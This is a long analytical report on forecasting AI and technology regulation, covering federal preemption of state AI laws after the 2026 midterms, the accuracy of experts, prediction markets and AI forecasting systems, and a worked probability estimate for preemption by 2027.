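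The two sides were bargaining over which state AI laws to preempt as well as for how long. The proposals narrowed from nearly every such law to those imposing three kinds of duty on developers, a bigger retreat than the one from ten years to three. Shortening the period did not satisfy opponents such as Carson, who called preemption itself a "generational mistake" in response to the three-year draft in June. Opponents could keep state laws by refusing a deal, and averages of the two sides' positions predict worst in that situation.

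### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act expires then unless Congress passes it first. Republicans who want preemption therefore have a reason to hurry, but they would still need Democratic votes in the Senate. The chance of a preemption law before the deadline is about 2%, nearly all of it from a last-minute addition to a must-pass bill.

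Trahan has already changed the terms of the negotiation for the next Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that her outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. State laws stricter than the federal one would stay in force, whereas the original proposal would have blocked them for ten years.

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but think they could bring a federal standard. There are good reasons to expect one. Bullock describes a remarkable change in the administration's attitude since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. After months of dismissing national security risks from AI, Trump signed an order in June setting up voluntary reviews of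 new frontier models. Congress could also build on the three state frontier laws, which already resemble one another, and the June draft used their $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted outside audits in Illinois, so a federal audit rule would add little to their burden.

The floor that makes a bill acceptable to Democrats also removes most of what companies wanted from it. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. With a floor, a company would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state law. Companies could also expect years of lawsuits over which state laws count as "more protective". Industry would so have little reason to press Republican senators for the votes that Democrats need to reach 60, and Trump would have to sign the result. Democrats can wait, because the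 states are passing AI laws on their own.

A deal depends mainly on whether companies would accept a federal law that overrides only some state AI rules. If companies insist that states can't go beyond the federal rules at all, Democrats can block the bill, and if Democrats insist that states can always go further, Republicans can block it. The most likely compromise would override the three state frontier laws and leave other state AI laws alone. Congress has an estimated chance of about 15% of enacting any law that expressly overrides some state AI rules by the end of 2028. That is about half the 31% rate at which policy changed within two years on the 98 lobbying issues, because many of those changes did not need an act of Congress.

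A broad freeze like the one attempted in 2025 is much less likely, at perhaps 2% by the same date. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* stood at 34% for a freeze at some point before 2030, with five people betting. That was probably too high even then, because the freeze's backers had just failed twice in a Congress their own party controlled.

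## The record of forecasters, markets and AI systems on policy questions

Showing whether markets are good at predicting policy takes a long series of forecasts, all scored the same way, and five people's bets on a freeze of state AI laws are too few. Researchers have collected records like this since the 1980s, first from political experts and most recently from AI systems.

### Experts, amateurs and simple rules

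The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades asking 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. Most questions had three possible answers: no change, more of something, or less of it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock scored more than 80,000 of these forecasts against simple rules, such as always betting on no change or on the latest trend continuing. He found no subject on which the experts clearly beat these rules.

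From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on several hundred questions about world events. Tetlock and another psychologist, Barbara Mellers, led a team called the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers and did so much better than its rivals that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into teams of "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, so their lead came mostly from skill.

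Forecasters' accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did better than other volunteers looking 100 days ahead, but the experts in Tetlock's earlier study were close to chance when forecasting five years ahead. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, a period that covers only the last stage of a typical regulation fight. The AI Act's main high-risk duties were more than six years from taking effect when the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021.

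Few policy experts have a Brier score, because they rarely give numerical probabilities. Tetlock said at a June 2026 conference that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). If the event happens, a 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 and an 80% forecast has a score of 0.04. He added that prominent experts have little reason to be more precise, since they risk losing status if they are wrong.

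Subject expertise may not improve forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. But with so few questions, a modest advantage for either group would be hard to detect.

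### Predicting the Supreme Court

Court rulings are the easiest policy decisions to score, because the Supreme Court decides dozens of cases a year and nearly all end in "affirm" or "reverse". Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) compared a statistical model's forecasts for the 2002 term with those of 83 legal experts in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*. They posted both sets of forecasts online before the Court heard arguments.

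The researchers trained the model on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided, building a decision tree for each justice. The model used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party had brought it, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. Sandra Day O'Connor's tree predicted a vote to reverse whenever the lower court's ruling was liberal. Two cases about affirmative action in university admissions were identical on the six facts, so the model predicted the same vote from her in both and was right about only one.

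The experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. Each forecast only cases in their own field and could read anything they liked. They were right on 101 of 171 predictions (59%), while the model was right on 51 of 68 cases (75%). The experts and the model predicted the votes of individual justices about equally well. The experts did worse on outcomes largely because they predicted O'Connor's votes poorly, and she often cast the deciding vote.

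The model's advantage over the experts was smaller than it sounds. When a majority of the experts on a case agreed, they were right in 40 of 61 cases (66%), and chance could explain the remaining gap between them and the model. The Court also reverses roughly two-thirds of the cases it agrees to hear, so always predicting "reverse" would probably have been more accurate than the individual experts and not much less accurate than the model.

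The experts did better than the model on narrow procedural disputes. In one about moving a case from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a 9–0 affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. There were only eight such cases, but the results suggest that reading the legal papers helps when a case depends on technical wording, as many disputes over agency rules do.

Later models have used far more data. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of briefs, lower-court decisions and transcripts. He compared the model with the earlier work and with FantasySCOTUS, a website where the public predicts rulings.

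| Method | Cases tested | Right on outcomes | Right on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts, individually | 2002 term | 59% | 68% |
| Six-fact model | 2002 term | 75% | 67% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's model | Nearly two centuries | 70% | 72% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 term | 76% | 80% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 term | 82% | 74% |

The third model, from *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), had the harder task of predicting the behavior of justices from many different eras. Stiglitz correctly predicted the outcomes of about three more cases than the crowd in a term of 50 to 60, but the crowd predicted justices' votes more accurately.

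Stiglitz's model makes its prediction once oral argument ends, and it did noticeably worse without the argument transcripts. Betting prices also became more accurate after oral argument in the challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs. Polymarket traders gave the government about a 40% chance of winning before the Supreme Court heard the case on 5 November 2025, and about 25% afterward. The Court ruled against the tariffs in February 2026, so the hearing improved the forecast's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.06.

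*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the 2025 term. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the paper concluded that the usual measures made the models look better than they were.

Most technology rules never reach the Supreme Court, and a panel of three appeals judges usually decides challenges to them. A model that predicts rulings from individual judges' past decisions is therefore of little use until the panel is known, as with the 2024 net neutrality order.

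### What market prices on politics are worth

Betting exchanges produce far more forecasts than any tournament. Nam Anh Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 to check whether prices match frequencies. For each group of trades, Le estimated

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p),

where p is the price, P is how often such contracts end in "yes", and logit(x) is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). Prices are well calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%.

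Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every horizon. On Kalshi, the slope b was 1.83 between a week and a month before a contract closed and 1.73 at longer horizons. If the intercept a is 0, a slope of 1.73 means that events priced at 20% happen about 8% of the time and those priced at 70% about 81%. Large trades made this bias worse on Kalshi, which is surprising because people who bet more should know more. Le found no reliable effect of trade size on Polymarket.

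This suggests that when traders price a law at 20% months ahead, its actual chance of passing is lower. But Le's political category combines elections with government policy, so the gap could be larger or smaller for laws alone. The finding also doesn't cover Manifold, where people bet play money and where most of the long-dated questions on AI law have traded.

Always answering "no" works much less well on these exchanges than on bills in Congress. Political contracts ended in "yes" 40.2% of the time on Kalshi and 30.7% on Polymarket, so "no" was right 60% and 69% of the time. Forecasting the exchange's base rate for every contract would produce Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.21. Exchanges list questions that people disagree about enough to trade on, which excludes most of the hopeless bills that make "no" so safe in Congress. A "no" can also mean that policy changed, as when a contract pays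 out only if a rule survives.

Accuracy also depends on how many people trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found that exchanges beat poll-based models on the 2024 presidential race, but that Kalshi's markets on individual House seats, which were open for only six days and attracted little money, were less accurate. On which party would control the House, a trader who trusted the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight would have made 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi's prices and 40 cents against Polymarket's. Contracts on technology laws, such as Polymarket's small one on California's SB 1047, usually resemble the House markets more than the presidential one.

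One comparison covers only policy decisions. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* scored forecasts of whether four central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, would raise, hold or cut interest rates. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, superforecasters had an average score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159, where lower is better, and the superforecasters were more accurate on 76% of days. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it was comparing its own product with a competitor's. The effective sample is also smaller than 1,756, because hundreds of the forecasts concern the same few meetings.

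Interest rate decisions are among the easiest policy questions to forecast because the date is fixed, the only options are to raise, hold or cut, and officials hint at the decision beforehand. Legislation is harder to forecast because legislators can postpone a vote indefinitely or rewrite the bill the night before.

### Bets on the TikTok law

Some of the error in policy forecasts comes from how the questions are worded. Traders bet on several versions of roughly the same question about the TikTok law, which survived in court but went unenforced for a year, until ByteDance sold control of the US business.

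| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will the US ban TikTok before May 2025? (Polymarket) | Yes | Token holders decided that a law in force is a ban |
| Will Trump delay or overturn the law by 27 January 2025? (Polymarket) | Yes, by its wording | He signed an order on 20 January |
| Will a ban become legally enforceable between 22 January and 30 April 2025? (Polymarket) | Probably no, by its wording | He renewed the order before it lapsed |
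| Will ByteDance own the American TikTok at the end of 2025? (Manifold) | Yes | The sale closed in January 2026 |

The rules for the second question, reproduced on Struct, counted any executive action that delayed enforcement, even if a court then blocked it. Under the contract text on Struct, the answer to the third was "yes" if Trump's order expired before TikTok complied, whether or not anyone then enforced the law. The rules for a contract covering all of 2025, also on Struct, required a ban to have "gone into effect", and the answer was "no" if a sale brought TikTok into compliance.

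The first two questions could therefore both end in "yes", although most people would call them opposites. Suppose a forecaster in early January 2025 had foreseen that TikTok would go dark for a few hours and then carry on as before, and so had given a ban a 10% chance. On the first question, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip. Days before the deadline, Kalshi's price for a ban was 89%, ten points above Polymarket's, according to crypto.news. Kalshi's price would score 0.01 if a legal ban counts even when it isn't enforced, and 0.79 if the question required Americans to lose the app.

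Some commentators rejected the word "ban". Pirate Wires (2025), an American technology publication, argued the day after Trump's inauguration that "there has never been a ban", only a law that forced ByteDance to sell.

Manifold's *At EOY 2025, will ByteDance own the American version of TikTok?* avoided most of this trouble. Its author noted that other questions used vague terms or described an earlier stage of the process, and asked instead who would own the business on a given date, which anyone could check. But the answer depended on the date, and a deadline one month later would have reversed it.

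### Forecasts of AI regulation

It is hard to score forecasters fairly on the few technology law questions that have resolved. On the forecasting site Metaculus, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* The 92 forecasters ended at 99%, and the answer was "yes", for a nearly perfect score of 0.0001. But the question stayed open until the official text appeared in July 2024, seven months after negotiators announced the deal. A forecast from November 2023 would have been more informative, because France, Germany and Italy were then trying to remove those rules.

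Market prices from before the result are available for four other questions. Traders gave SB 1047 a 46% chance of becoming law shortly before Governor Newsom criticised it. They gave California's and New York's 2025 bills 51% and 25%, and a TikTok ban 79%. These prices have an average Brier score of 0.26 if Governor Hochul's December signature counts as a yes for New York, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A forecaster who gave the status quo an 80% chance on each question would have scored 0.34, if the ban already written into law counts as the status quo for TikTok.

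Traders beat a rule of betting on no change, but four questions are far too few to establish a difference. The New York question accounts for more than half of the traders' total error, and leaving it out would lower their average error to 0.17. The questions also attracted attention because their results were in doubt, so they included few of the easy cases in which the rule is usually right. In October 2025, Metaculus forecast a 1% chance that Congress would pass a federal AI regulation bill before 2026.

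Forecasts that look further ahead are harder to judge. In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gathered about 20 forecasters and AI specialists for two days to estimate the effects of various policies. They saw little chance of meaningful US action before 2027. Metaculus warned that only five or six people on average had answered each question and that readers should not treat the results as authoritative.

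With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast has been right so far if "meaningful action" means a federal law on the most advanced models. It looks less accurate if the phrase also covers executive orders and state laws. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. A company that took the forecast to mean there would be no regulation would have been unprepared.

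Another such question has been open on Metaculus since at least October 2025, when forecasters gave a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. The order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up voluntary reviews, so it does not meet the condition that checks be mandatory. A forecaster who expected "something like federal testing" would be largely right about the policy but would get no credit for it on this question.

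### AI systems against human forecasters

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on mixed sets of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores them on events that have not happened yet. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. A follow-up, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, measured the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters.

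Metaculus runs a contest between a team of its ten best-performing bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, it compared them on 99 questions and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

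| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer 2026 gap is too small to distinguish from a tie, but professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately.

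Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, the company points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because the humans and bots answered the same questions in the same months.

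Superforecasters had expected a longer wait. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median forecast, in a survey published in February 2026, was that AI would beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028.

The "market questions" that make up half of ForecastBench have a second problem. They come from sites such as Polymarket and Manifold, and forecasters receive the current market price with each question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many forecasters improved on that price. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than they would have by repeating the price. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had reliably done better.

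Evidence on politics alone is thinner. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave language models resolved Polymarket questions with no news, no search and no price. On about 1,500 questions of all kinds that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for always stating the base rate. On the political questions alone their results were:

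| Model | Political questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 0.183 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 0.220 |

The newer Opus model did worse than the older one, but with 64 questions that could be luck. Lack of access to news also puts a model at a serious disadvantage on politics, where a governor's latest statement can matter more than anything in its training data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.227 on 300 Kalshi questions and cited 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for superforecasters on similar ones. That comparison is between different forecasters answering different questions. All these models are also well behind those of late 2026.

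The bots that compete on Metaculus search the news and answer questions on subjects including politics, elections and law, but the published results do not score those subjects separately. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions in spring 2026, the closest match to "will this bill pass?". The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close. He reports that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.

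AI systems could be most useful for forecasting bills that no exchange lists. Metaculus instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, which is good advice for most of the more than 1,500 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2026. The best bots in one of its 2025 contests spent about $1.40 per question, so forecasting all of those bills would cost around $2,100. No human panel could do that, and nobody would pay traders to do it. No one has tested whether the forecasts would be any better than each legislature's base rate. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, most of the predictive accuracy on AI bills came from knowing which legislature had the bill.

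## Which rule would have predicted the six fights

A forecaster without a market price or an AI system can apply a rule of thumb on the first day of a fight. Four common ones are that nothing will change, that the sides will split the difference, that the side with more resources will win, and that the president or governing party will get its way. Each rule's accuracy on the six fights depends heavily on how long the forecaster waits before checking the outcome.

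### Scoring the four rules

Each result falls into one of three classes, scored on a scale from 0 to 100. "No change" (0) means the existing policy survived, "full" (100) means the side seeking change got most of what it wanted, and "middle" (50) covers anything clearly in between. Genetically modified (GM) crops have two rows because the United States and Europe had opposite outcomes.

The better-resourced side wanted no change in five of the seven rows. The exceptions are online piracy, where the bills' supporters spent more in total, and preemption, which large technology companies wanted. Among governments, the Clinton administration and the European Commission favoured the new crops, so they count as "no change". Barack Obama's FCC wanted net neutrality rules, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and Donald Trump backed preemption. The White House declined to support the piracy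 bills. Governor Gavin Newsom wanted a milder law than SB 1047, so he counts as "middle".

In the last four columns, the first verdict is for two years after the start and the second is for December 2026.

| Fight and start | After two years | December 2026 | No change | Split the difference | Richer side | President or governing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops, United States, 1996 | No change | Middle | Right, wrong | Wrong, right | Right, wrong | Right, wrong |
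| GM crops, Europe, 1996 | No change | Middle | Right, wrong | Wrong, right | Right, wrong | Right, wrong |
| Online piracy, May 2011 | No change | No change | Right, right | Wrong, wrong | Wrong, wrong | Right, right |
| Net neutrality, January 2009 | Full | No change | Wrong, right | Wrong, wrong | Wrong, right | Right, wrong |
| EU AI Act, April 2021 | No change | Middle | Right, wrong | Wrong, right | Right, wrong | Wrong, wrong |
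| California frontier AI, February 2024 | Middle | Middle | Wrong, wrong | Right, right | Wrong, wrong | Right, right |
| Preemption, May 2025 | No change (19 months) | No change | Right, right | Wrong, wrong | Wrong, wrong | Wrong, wrong |
| **Correct out of 7** | | | 5, then 3 | 1, then 4 | 3, then 1 | 5, then 2 |
| **Average miss** | | | 21, then 29 | 43, then 21 | 50, then 57 | 29, then 50 |

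Predicting no change and predicting the president's position each worked in five of seven rows after two years, and both did worse by December 2026. Predicting the midpoint between the two sides worked in one row after two years and in four by December 2026. Predicting the richer side's position had the largest average error at both dates.

The longer a fight lasts, the more likely something will have changed. Of the 98 Washington lobbying issues, 69% had seen no change after two years and 59% had seen none after four. The waits in the last column of results also range from 19 months for preemption to 30 years for the crops.

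### Where the scores depend on judgement

| Choice made in the table | Reasonable alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act is "middle", because its content fell between the institutions' positions and its main high-risk duties have not started | "Full", because the law passed | December 2026: split the difference falls from 4 to 3, governing party rises from 2 to 3 |
| GM crops in Europe are "middle", because farmers grow almost none but import large amounts as feed | "Full", if only growing counts | December 2026: split the difference falls from 4 to 3 |
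| The net neutrality fight starts with Obama's inauguration | It starts in 2005, with the FCC's voluntary guidelines | Two years: no change rises from 5 to 6, richer side from 3 to 4 |
| Supporters of the piracy bills were richer, going by total lobbying | Opponents were, going by the number of industry lobbyists | Richer side rises from 3 to 4 and from 1 to 2 |
| The 2010 net neutrality rules are "full" | "Middle", because the FCC did not reclassify internet access | Two years: split the difference rises from 1 to 2, president falls from 5 to 4 |

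With both European changes made, the rule of splitting the difference would have two correct predictions in December 2026, while the rule of no change would have three. Anyone scoring these fights now also knows how they ended, which makes it easy to choose classes that make a preferred rule look accurate.

The president's column also overstates how well the rule predicts, because the White House took eight months to state its view of the piracy bills and Newsom took seven to hint at his view of SB 1047. On the first day, the rule would have produced only five forecasts, three of which were right after two years.

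### When each rule helped

Predicting **no change** worked when one side liked the existing policy and could keep it by refusing a deal, as opponents of the piracy bills and of preemption could. The rule was also right about the AI Act in April 2023, but only because the European Parliament was still two months from adopting its position. It failed when a few officials could act without the other side's consent, as the FCC's three Democrats did in 2010.

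**Splitting the difference** only predicts the outcome if a law passes, which is more likely when both sides would be worse off without one. American food companies fought mandatory GM labels for years, and Congress created a national standard only after Vermont passed its own law and the companies faced the prospect of different rules in each state. In Europe, governments that favoured GM crops kept giving way because they feared a dispute would break up the common market in food.

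The rule also requires a compromise that can be written into law. Legislators can halve a fine or drop a clause from a safety bill, as California's did. But internet access has to be classified as either a telecommunications service or an information service, and a state law stricter than the federal one is either overridden or left in force. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn could halve the length of the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but many opponents objected to overriding the states at all.

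The **richer side** rule gave the same forecast as the no-change rule in five rows. It differed only on piracy and preemption, where the richer side wanted change, and it was wrong both times. So in these fights, knowing which side had more money didn't improve on forecasts based on existing policy. The rule should work best when a rich group defends the status quo or faces no organised opposition, but all six fights had organised opponents.

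More recent state and election results don't support the rule that the richer side wins either. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's view that pro-AI political funds and Elon Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections, got almost nothing for it. These defeats are visible, but nobody has counted the bills that legislators never introduced because a rich industry would have fought them.

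The **president or governing party** rule worked best where one office could decide alone, such as a governor with a veto or an FCC majority. It failed on preemption because Trump needed nearly every Republican senator in 2025 and would have needed 60 votes for an ordinary bill. A president can still affect the outcome outside Congress. In 2026, a Utah bill on frontier AI died in the state senate after a letter from the administration, which had called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter may not have been decisive, but a forecaster watching only Congress would have missed it. The rule's prediction also goes out of date when the presidency changes hands, as happened with net neutrality.

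Late public involvement upset forecasts based on the sides' opening positions in three of the fights. Protests stopped the piracy bills in January 2012, European shoppers turned retailers against GM crops after 1996, and an advertising campaign cut support for California's labelling measure by about 18 points. Each time, the side asking people to say no gained. Millions of comments on net neutrality in 2017 had no visible effect because three commissioners had already committed. Forecasters should therefore allow for a late swing when many lawmakers have yet to take a position, and for a much smaller one when the decision-makers have already taken theirs.

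### A worked forecast: preemption by the end of 2027

The calculation below illustrates the method by estimating the probability that Congress will pass a law preempting state AI laws by the end of 2027. Preemption here means a federal statute that stops states from enforcing at least some AI rules stricter than the federal ones. The estimate could be wrong if the judgements used in it are wrong.

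**Reference class and base rate.** The 98 lobbying issues are a reasonable starting class because the fight is over a policy and several bills could settle it. Policy changed on 31% of them within two years. Only about 13 months remain until the end of 2027, so if change is equally likely in every month, the chance is

1 − 0.69^(13/24) = 18%.

Many of the policy changes on those issues did not need an act of Congress. Halving the figure to allow for that gives a 9% starting chance that Congress passes any law on advanced AI developers.

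The forecast gets no increase for the stage the leading bill has reached. That bill, the FRONTIER Act, expires on 3 January 2027, as does any approval House committees have given to similar bills. Its sponsors can reintroduce the existing text, which saves them months, but the bill will formally start again.

**Positions of the president and the majority.** The change in party control matters less than it might seem. Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2017) lists the number of bills introduced and laws enacted in each Congress. Three recent Congresses resemble the next one, because in each the opposition had just won control of one or both chambers for a president's last two years.

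| Congress | Share of bills enacted | Share in the Congress before |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–88, under Ronald Reagan | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| 2007–08, under George W. Bush | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 2015–16, under Barack Obama | 3.2% | 3.3% |

The larger adjustment comes from what the two sides want. In March 2026 the White House asked for a single national standard, and Democrats have called AI a priority, so both want some federal law. Significant change followed within two years on 17 of the 98 issues overall, and on 7 of the 12 where the administration sought it. The odds of change (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were therefore nearly seven times as high on those 12 issues as overall. But here the president and the majority want different laws, so this forecast only doubles the odds, from 0.10 to 0.20, which makes the chance of a law 17%.

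In practice, Democrats would need the president's signature to pass a law. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Congress overrode only 49 of 444 regular vetoes (11%) between 1947 and 2016, according to Brookings. Early counts gave Democrats as many as 56 senators and 261 House members, which would still leave them 11 senators and 29 House members short of an override.

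If a law passes, the options for its content are mutually exclusive, so each needs its own probability. Representative Lori Trahan's November outline would make the FRONTIER Act a floor, leaving stricter state laws in place, while the July text would override state rules in three areas. The need for Trump's signature gives Republicans some leverage to restore the override. A reasonable split is 50% for a floor or no override, 45% for a narrow override like the July text, and 5% for something broader.

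The chance of preemption is therefore 17% × 50%, or **about 8%**.

### How far the reference class moves the answer

Repeating the calculation with other starting classes, and keeping both later adjustments the same, gives very different results.

| Reference class | Starting chance of a law | After doubling the odds | Chance of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI bill in Congress | 2.5% | 5% | 2% |
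| Federal regulation of social media since 2016 | 7% | 14% | 7% |
| The 98 lobbying issues | 9% | 17% | 8% |
| Bills approved by a committee | 27% | 43% | 21% |

The social media class is based on Newton's warning, reported by Newsroom America, that the debate after 2016 never produced meaningful regulation from Congress. That means no successes in the five Congresses since January 2017. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common correction for small samples, gives 1 in 7, or 14%, for a two-year Congress and about 7% for one year. Counting the 2024 TikTok law as meaningful regulation would give a higher starting estimate.

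The single-bill class is too pessimistic because members will probably introduce several bills on the subject, and the committee class is too optimistic because the approvals lapse in January. Even without these two classes, the forecast depends on what the question counts as preemption. Trahan's floor would override weaker state laws. If that counted, nearly any law with a floor would produce a "yes", and the chance of a "yes" would be close to 17%.

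Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, to pass in the first few months of 2027. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Hashim adds that the political funds backed by the AI industry did badly in the midterms and that Trump may change advisers after the heavy defeat. These are good reasons to raise the 17% starting estimate, but Hashim gives no probability, and passage within months would be very fast for a contested bill. If the chance of a law were 50% and the forecast of its content stayed the same, the chance of preemption would be 25%.

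In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) sees the same election as upending Republican plans to override state AI laws. Hashim and Rijo can both be right, because the election made a federal AI law more likely to pass but less likely to override state laws. A single estimate of the chance of "preemption passing" would hide these opposite effects.

On 30 May 2026, before the election, Polymarket bettors gave a federal AI safety law a 13% chance of passing by the end of the year, with about $99,000 traded, according to *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026). That estimate covered seven months under a Republican Congress, so it is consistent with a 17% chance over 13 months, nearly all under a Democratic one.

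If either chamber passes a frontier AI bill in 2027, the starting chance of a law should rise from 9% towards 38%, the rate at which bills from a group of successful lawmakers became law after passing one chamber. If the bill's text overrides stricter state laws, the 50% discount for content no longer applies, though the other chamber could still remove that clause, as the Senate did in 2025.
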